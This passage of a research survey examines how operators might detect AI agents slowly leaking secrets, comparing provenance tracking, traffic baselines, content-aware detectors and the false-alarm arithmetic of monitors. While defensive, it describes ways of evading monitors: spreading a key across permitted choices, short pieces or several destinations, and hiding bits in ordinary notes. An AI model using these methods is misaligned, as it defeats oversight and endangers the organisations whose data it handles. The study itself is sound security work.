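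Costa and colleagues accept this limit. FIDES restricts direct flows of data, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Their model also excludes timing and the length of network packets. They argue that preventing these leaks completely would amount to banning the agent from any publicly visible action once it had used a tool that might read confidential data. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise allow outside data to determine which of a multi-CaMeL program's existing branches runs.

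*SPA* (2026) closes part of this gap by also labelling the condition under which each step runs. If a step uses data $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its label is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = pc \sqcup \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(x_n)$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the label of $x$, $pc$ is the label of the condition, and $\sqcup$ combines labels as in the personnel example. Because the condition depends on the patient's record, both page visits now carry the record's label, and a rule against sending that data to the public web blocks them. The drawback is more label creep, since everything the agent does inside such a branch becomes restricted too.

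Tracking can easily overlook information that leaks through a program's conditions. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL misses some of these leaks. For example, a program might set an answer to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a record meets some condition. If the record doesn't meet it, the change never runs and the answer may keep its original label, although "no" now reveals something about the record. CaMeL's retries after failed attempts can also leak information, because whether a policy blocked the first attempt may depend on the data.

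A long series of choices between permitted actions can carry a whole key. An agent that makes 10,000 requests, picking one of two permitted addresses each time, could send 39 keys of 256 bits a day if it made those requests daily. FIDES can recognise that a yes-or-no answer carries one bit, but a policy that accepts each answer separately would accept 256 of them, enough for a whole key. The operator would need to add up the bits for each secret and each recipient, as Metere's capacity budget does for each destination.

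### Provenance as a detection signal

Most of these systems use provenance to block actions, and their tests count the attacks that got through. If an operator treated every blocked action as an alert, the false-alarm rate could be high. Turning on FIDES's policies reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by about 11 percentage points on average, which suggests that at least one harmless task in ten would trigger an alert. But untrusted text caused many of those blocks, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a secrecy rule alone would trigger an alert.

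Cai and colleagues tested provenance tracking as a detection method. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's logs after a run to reconstruct which sources reached which outbound actions. It first looks for shared wording or similar meaning between a source and an action. If it finds neither, it removes or alters the source and estimates whether the agent would still have taken the action. This second check is meant to catch sources that change what the agent does without appearing in the output.

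The test covered 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alerts were correct. On a measure that combines the two, it scored 0.928 and FIDES scored 0.522. The researchers built the benchmark around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint targets, and they used FIDES as a detector although it is designed to block actions. In real traffic, where leaks are much rarer than in a benchmark, a far smaller share of alerts would be correct.

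The audit adds only about 0.25 seconds per unit of work, but it runs after the agent has acted, which is too late if the secret is a single key. NeuroTaint would probably also be less reliable when a key is sent in four-character pieces, because the pieces share almost no wording or meaning with their source, and the second check could fail if the agent would have contacted the same site anyway. Cai and colleagues excluded data hidden in look-alike characters.

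Lan and colleagues, who showed that an agent can send a secret in pieces, recommend provenance tracking but didn't include it among the defences they tested. A direct test would have an agent leak a labelled secret at several speeds, and would record how many bytes got out before the first correct alert and how many false alarms harmless work triggered. AgentDojo's success rates and NeuroTaint's scores don't measure what rate of leakage can be detected.

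## Which signals hold up on real agent traffic?

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well any of these signals detects a slow leak in real agent traffic. Researchers have recorded agents at work and tested detectors on the recordings, but mostly against other kinds of attack. An organisation's agents may make hundreds of thousands of harmless requests for each one that leaks data, so even a detector with a very low error rate can raise far more false alerts than real ones.

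### What normal traffic looks like

To set a baseline, an operator needs to know how much an agent's traffic varies when nothing is wrong. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, released what they believe is the first dataset of network traffic from agents running on the user's side. It covers 3,114 runs of 20 tasks by five combinations of agent software (Claude Code, Codex or Qwen Code) and model. The averages below are the published totals divided by the number of runs, and they count traffic in both directions.

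| Type of task | Runs | Network flows per run (roughly, connections) | Megabytes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking code | 516 | 40 | 65 |
| Answering general questions | 1,014 | 88 | 16 |
| Assessing scientific evidence | 853 | 50 | 10 |
| Operating websites and apps | 315 | 219 | 47 |
| Cyber attacks and other misuse | 416 | 132 | 74 |

An agent that switched from scientific evidence tasks to coding would move about 6.5 times as much data per task while opening a fifth fewer connections. A volume baseline might raise a false alarm, while a count of connections would show a drop in activity. Separate baselines for each type of task would help, but the operator would first have to identify the task type. The best of 13 detectors that Li and colleagues tested identified it correctly from encrypted traffic 73% of the time. The agent's own logs would be a better source.

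An agent's choice of tools also affects which destinations appear in its traffic. Claude Code passes its web searches to the model's provider, so a search looks like more traffic to that provider. When it fetches a page itself, the traffic also includes a DNS lookup and a connection to the site. Two agents doing the same research can therefore contact very different sets of destinations. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that patterns in encrypted traffic can identify particular agents, so a baseline from one agent probably won't fit another.

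The dataset consists of separate benchmark tasks, with no real users' accounts or messages, so it can't show how much one agent's daily total varies over several weeks. The cumulative-sum test needs that figure. *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring* (Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner, 2026) used traffic from a simulator, which is even further from real work. Companies that run agents must have much better records, but those records contain customers' data, which is probably why they stay private.

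### Why a baseline goes out of date

Normal behaviour can change even if the operator changes nothing. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before handing control back to the user. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic thinks this may be partly because experienced users came to trust the tool with longer jobs. An alert set at the October level would have gone off more and more often.

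Providers can also update a model without changing its name. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a reversal within a month in a version of GPT-4o with a fixed date in its name, and attributes it to a silent update. But all eight later runs scored exactly zero, so a fault in the test may instead have caused the reversal. Neither result concerns network traffic, so it is still unknown how much an update shifts a traffic baseline.

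An operator could check whether a model or tool update has changed an agent's traffic by running the same set of harmless tasks every week. If traffic on those tasks changes, the model or its tools have probably changed. If that traffic stays the same while daily totals rise, the agent either has new work or is leaking data. Each task needs several runs, because a model's behaviour varies even without an update. In a 2023 comparison of GPT versions, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% to 7.0% of the time when asked again.

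*MCPShield* (2026) describes a system that checks whether an agent's outside tools have changed their behaviour. The system treats new domains as a warning sign, but the paper notes that they can be harmless.

### Tests on network flows and tool calls

Li and colleagues also tested whether their 13 detectors could recognise misuse. The detectors used the size, timing and direction of packets in 209 runs, of which 20 were misuse. All 13 scored above 90% accuracy, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 90.4%. One detector, AWF, scored exactly that because it caught only three of the 20 and wrongly flagged three harmless runs. Another, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17 and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless runs, or about 1%.

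Four of the detectors caught nearly every attack on a website but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Scanning a website changes the pattern of traffic, while writing malicious code looks much like writing any other code. The researchers didn't test a slow leak, but a few extra requests a day would probably be at least as hard to detect. They also hid the network addresses so the detectors couldn't memorise them, which meant the test couldn't measure how well destination novelty works as a signal.

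A monitor can better distinguish attacks from harmless activity if it reads the text of an agent's tool calls and the replies. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. A detector that used only each tool's name, a fingerprint of its input and the length of its reply scored 0.64. A similar detector that used the text of the inputs and replies scored 0.917, and a simpler method based on decision trees scored 0.975.

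This is good evidence that content matters, but it isn't evidence against checking destinations, timing or the length of outgoing messages, because the 0.64 detector used none of them. The false-alarm rates were high. The decision trees flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions, and on a second, harder dataset the best-scoring method flagged 21%. Zavrak cites an earlier study of agent traces that had a false-alarm rate of 66.7%.

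None of these tests involved slow leaks. The closest case to a leak hidden in a tool's input was an attack that changed only what the agent sent to a tool, and it was among the hardest to detect. In one test run, the 0.917 detector caught 37% of these sessions, compared with 87% when the attack also changed the replies.

Zavrak also showed that detectors can score misleadingly well when training and test sessions come from the same tasks. Under this split, the score of the detector without content rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because it had learned which tools each task used. Li and colleagues split their runs the same way, so their detectors may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. In Zavrak's main dataset, the attacked sessions all came from one model and the harmless ones from eight, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise that model's style.

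*TraceAegis* (2025) checks an agent's actions against conditions learned from its normal work. Zavrak reports that TraceAegis did well in its own tests but needs labelled examples for each kind of job.

The most useful figures from real work come from a product, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and decides whether to block an action before it runs. A quick first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower second check reconsiders those.

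| | After the first check | After both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Real cases of overstepping missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |

Many of the artificial leaks were disguised, and some were credentials placed in web addresses. Anthropic doesn't report results for leaks spread over many calls. All the figures are the developer's own, and the real tool calls came from its employees, who may use the tool differently from other customers.

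The classifier doesn't receive tool outputs, so text injected into them can't influence it. But this also prevents it from checking where a value came from, so it could misclassify a few characters of a key as an ordinary order number.

### What Google Cloud's detectors look for

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists about 50 detectors for agents that run on Google's servers. Most look for signs that an attacker has taken over the machine, such as malicious programs, searches for passwords or attempts to escape the agent's container. One looks for software that hides data inside other files. Another checks web addresses in a program's command line against Google's list of unsafe sites, which may not yet include an attacker's new domain.

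Five detectors scan audit logs for signs of data theft from Google's database services. One raises an alert when an agent saves a database table outside the organisation. According to Google Cloud's *Exfiltration*, the alert records the account responsible, the source and destination tables, and the query that copied the data. The documentation mentions no minimum amount of data needed to trigger it.

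But these detectors cover only copies and exports made through the database services. If an agent reads one customer's record into its prompt and puts that record in a web address, none of the listed detectors clearly applies. None is described as adding up small transfers over time.

A second service, described in Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, examines the record of a whole session afterwards. Simple statistical models pick out unusual sessions, a slower analysis judges them, and a third stage examines individual tool calls. The operator must store the text of prompts and responses. Each finding includes a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the session is to contain a real anomaly. The anomaly categories include excessive use of network bandwidth, which a slow leak avoids by definition. A session that the statistical models don't flag may never reach the slower analysis.

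Google's documentation describes what the two services look for but gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either.

### Two thousand false alerts and four true ones

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 agents that each make 2,000 requests a day, and one agent leaks a key in four of its requests. A detector that flags 0.1% of harmless requests would raise about 2,000 false alerts that day and at most four true ones, so at most about one alert in 500 would be real.

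Scoring larger units changes the count. Suppose each agent contacts 20 destinations a day and sends each one 100 requests.

| What the monitor scores | Items a day | False alerts at 0.1% | True alerts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each request | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Each agent, destination and day | 20,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Each agent and day | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

Grouping the requests doesn't produce these lower counts by itself, because the monitor still has to keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1% for the larger unit. If it raises an alert whenever a group contains at least one flagged request, the chance of a false alert in a group of 100 is

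$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

That comes to about 1,900 false alerts a day, hardly fewer than before. The monitor has to combine the evidence within each group. If it waits for three flagged requests from one agent to one destination, false alerts fall to about three a day. A detector that recognises 80% of leaking requests would still catch this leak 82% of the time. But by the third flag, at least three quarters of the key has left, unless the monitor holds each suspicious request until it has decided.

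The figure of three a day also depends on false alarms being independent, but in practice they cluster. If the 2,000 false flags come from 200 agents that each download ten files through signed links, waiting for three flags before alerting still produces 200 false alerts.

An agent could also split the leak across four destinations, with one request to each, so that no group reaches three flags. Scoring each agent's whole day would group those requests together. But agents average two false flags a day, so about 320 of the 1,000 would reach three by chance. A rule for the whole day therefore needs stronger evidence than a count of flags.

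An operator can tolerate more false alarms when blocking is automatic and the agent, not a person, deals with most of the blocks. If the 0.4% false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifier applied to these requests, it would wrongly block 8,000 a day. Claude Code can tolerate this rate because the agent receives the reason for each block and tries another way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the classifier's block rate did not change with session length. However, automatic blocking also gives a persistent leaker many chances to learn what gets through.

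### Seven signals compared

| Signal | What the monitor needs | What it catches | What defeats it | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Bytes sent by each agent | Databases and model weights | Small secrets, changes of task | DNS traffic and calculations for model servers |
| Request frequency | Weeks of request counts | Leaks that add many requests | Leaks of a few requests, bursts of normal work | Agents, but with other attacks |
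| Length | The size of each name, address or message | Long secrets sent whole | Short pieces, long harmless links | DNS traffic |
| Entropy | Readable text | Long random keys | Short pieces, ordinary words | DNS traffic and one inconclusive test on an agent |
| Distinct information | Readable text and a memory of what each recipient has received | Slow leaks of a few kilobytes | Single keys, many recipients | DNS traffic and people's web browsing |
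| Destination novelty | Past destinations and the account that receives the data | Even a single key sent to a new recipient | Familiar services and accounts | Attacks on real agents, with no false-alarm rate |
| Provenance | Labels that survive every step | Labelled data of any size or wording | Lost labels, leaks through a choice of actions | Agents, but mostly attacks completed in one go |

Only the destination novelty and provenance signals can catch a single key sent in short pieces. Both have been tried against agents, but nobody has measured how many alerts they would produce in an ordinary company over several months. The false-alarm rates for distinct information come from hundreds of billions of real DNS lookups, but few if any of those lookups came from agents.

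Provenance could produce a great many alerts. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) cites Cyberhaven, which classified 34.8% of the data that workers submit to AI tools as sensitive. Cyberhaven sells data protection, and its figure covers people rather than agents. If agents handle similar material, a rule that flags any sensitive data leaving the organisation would flag a lot of permitted work. Labels that list permitted readers, as in FIDES, should avoid many of those alerts.

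### When combining signals helps

Combining two signals reduces false alarms if harmless traffic rarely triggers both. For harmless requests,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $A$ is an alert from the first signal and $B$ an alert from the second. Suppose 1% of harmless requests go to a new destination and 1% contain an unusual amount of new text. If the two are unrelated, 0.01% of requests trigger both, or 200 of the 2 million. But an agent that starts using a new storage service sends long signed links to an unfamiliar domain, which triggers both alerts at once. If half of the harmless requests to new destinations also contain a lot of new text, the total is 10,000.

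Length, entropy and distinct information are often wrong in the same cases because all three are measured from the text. A signed link, for example, can trigger all three. Similarly, volume and request frequency both rise when an agent gets a bigger job. A text signal works better when combined with a record of who receives the data, because a signed link to the company's own storage account is usually harmless.

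*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) covers a related problem, finding unapproved agents on office computers. The paper's first two detection rules looked only at behaviour, such as whether a program talked to a remote service and ran commands. Both rules flagged every "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its runs.

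The test used only 12 artificial agents on one workstation and didn't involve leaks. When an agent connected only now and then, the detector caught it in about one scan in three. A leak monitor that samples traffic instead of recording all of it could miss a slow leak in the same way.

Requiring two alerts also increases the number of missed leaks. If each signal independently catches 80% of leaks, requiring both catches only 64%. For the most valuable secrets, an operator may prefer to act on either signal. An agent rarely has a good reason to send an access key to anyone except the service that issued it, so a provenance alert alone should be enough to block the request.

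Some leaks evade checks on volume, entropy and destination novelty all at once. For example, an agent could hide a few bits a day in the wording of its notes to a familiar contractor. Adding another check of the same kind won't help.

### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would use several weeks of real traffic from agents with different models and tools, including at least one model update. Researchers would set the detector's thresholds on the early weeks and test it on later weeks that include unfamiliar tasks. Because such traffic is private, companies might have to run the test themselves and publish only the results.

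The researchers would then add leaks of several sizes, from a single key to a customer table, and send each at several speeds, from all at once to a few bytes a day. Some leaks should go to new recipients and others through services the agent already uses. Some should result from an injected instruction and others from a shortcut the agent improvises.

Tests of a monitor should let the leaker know how it works and practise against a copy of it. A test using a fixed collection of old attacks would mainly measure whether the monitor recognises those attacks. The results should include the number of attempts the leaker had, since a monitor that withstands ten may fail after 1,000.

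The test also needs enough harmless traffic to measure a low false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ independent items, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless items with no false alarms. Five of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested raised none, but on only 189 harmless runs, so their true rate could be as high as 1.6%. Because the bound assumes independent items, a thousand days of one agent doing the same job would count for much less than a thousand days of different agents.

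The main outcome should be the amount of data lost before the leak stops, with every monitor allowed the same number of false alerts a day. If $S$ is the size of the secret and $b_i$ is the amount that leak $i$ would send before the monitor stops it, the average loss over $N$ leaks is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min(S, b_i)$$

If the monitor never detects a leak, the whole secret counts as lost. The researchers should measure the loss by how much of the secret the receiver can reconstruct.

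A monitor with a lower detection rate can still let less data escape. Suppose monitor A adds up the distinct information sent and catches every leak larger than 2 kB, but only after 2 kB has left. Monitor B checks recipients before anything leaves, and stops 60% of leaks completely but misses the rest.

| Secret | Average loss with monitor A | Average loss with monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 32-byte key | The whole key, every time | The whole key, 40% of the time |
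| 20 kB contract | 2 kB | 8 kB |

Monitor A has the higher detection rate and the smaller loss for contracts, but it is useless for keys because the whole key has leaked long before the monitor reacts.
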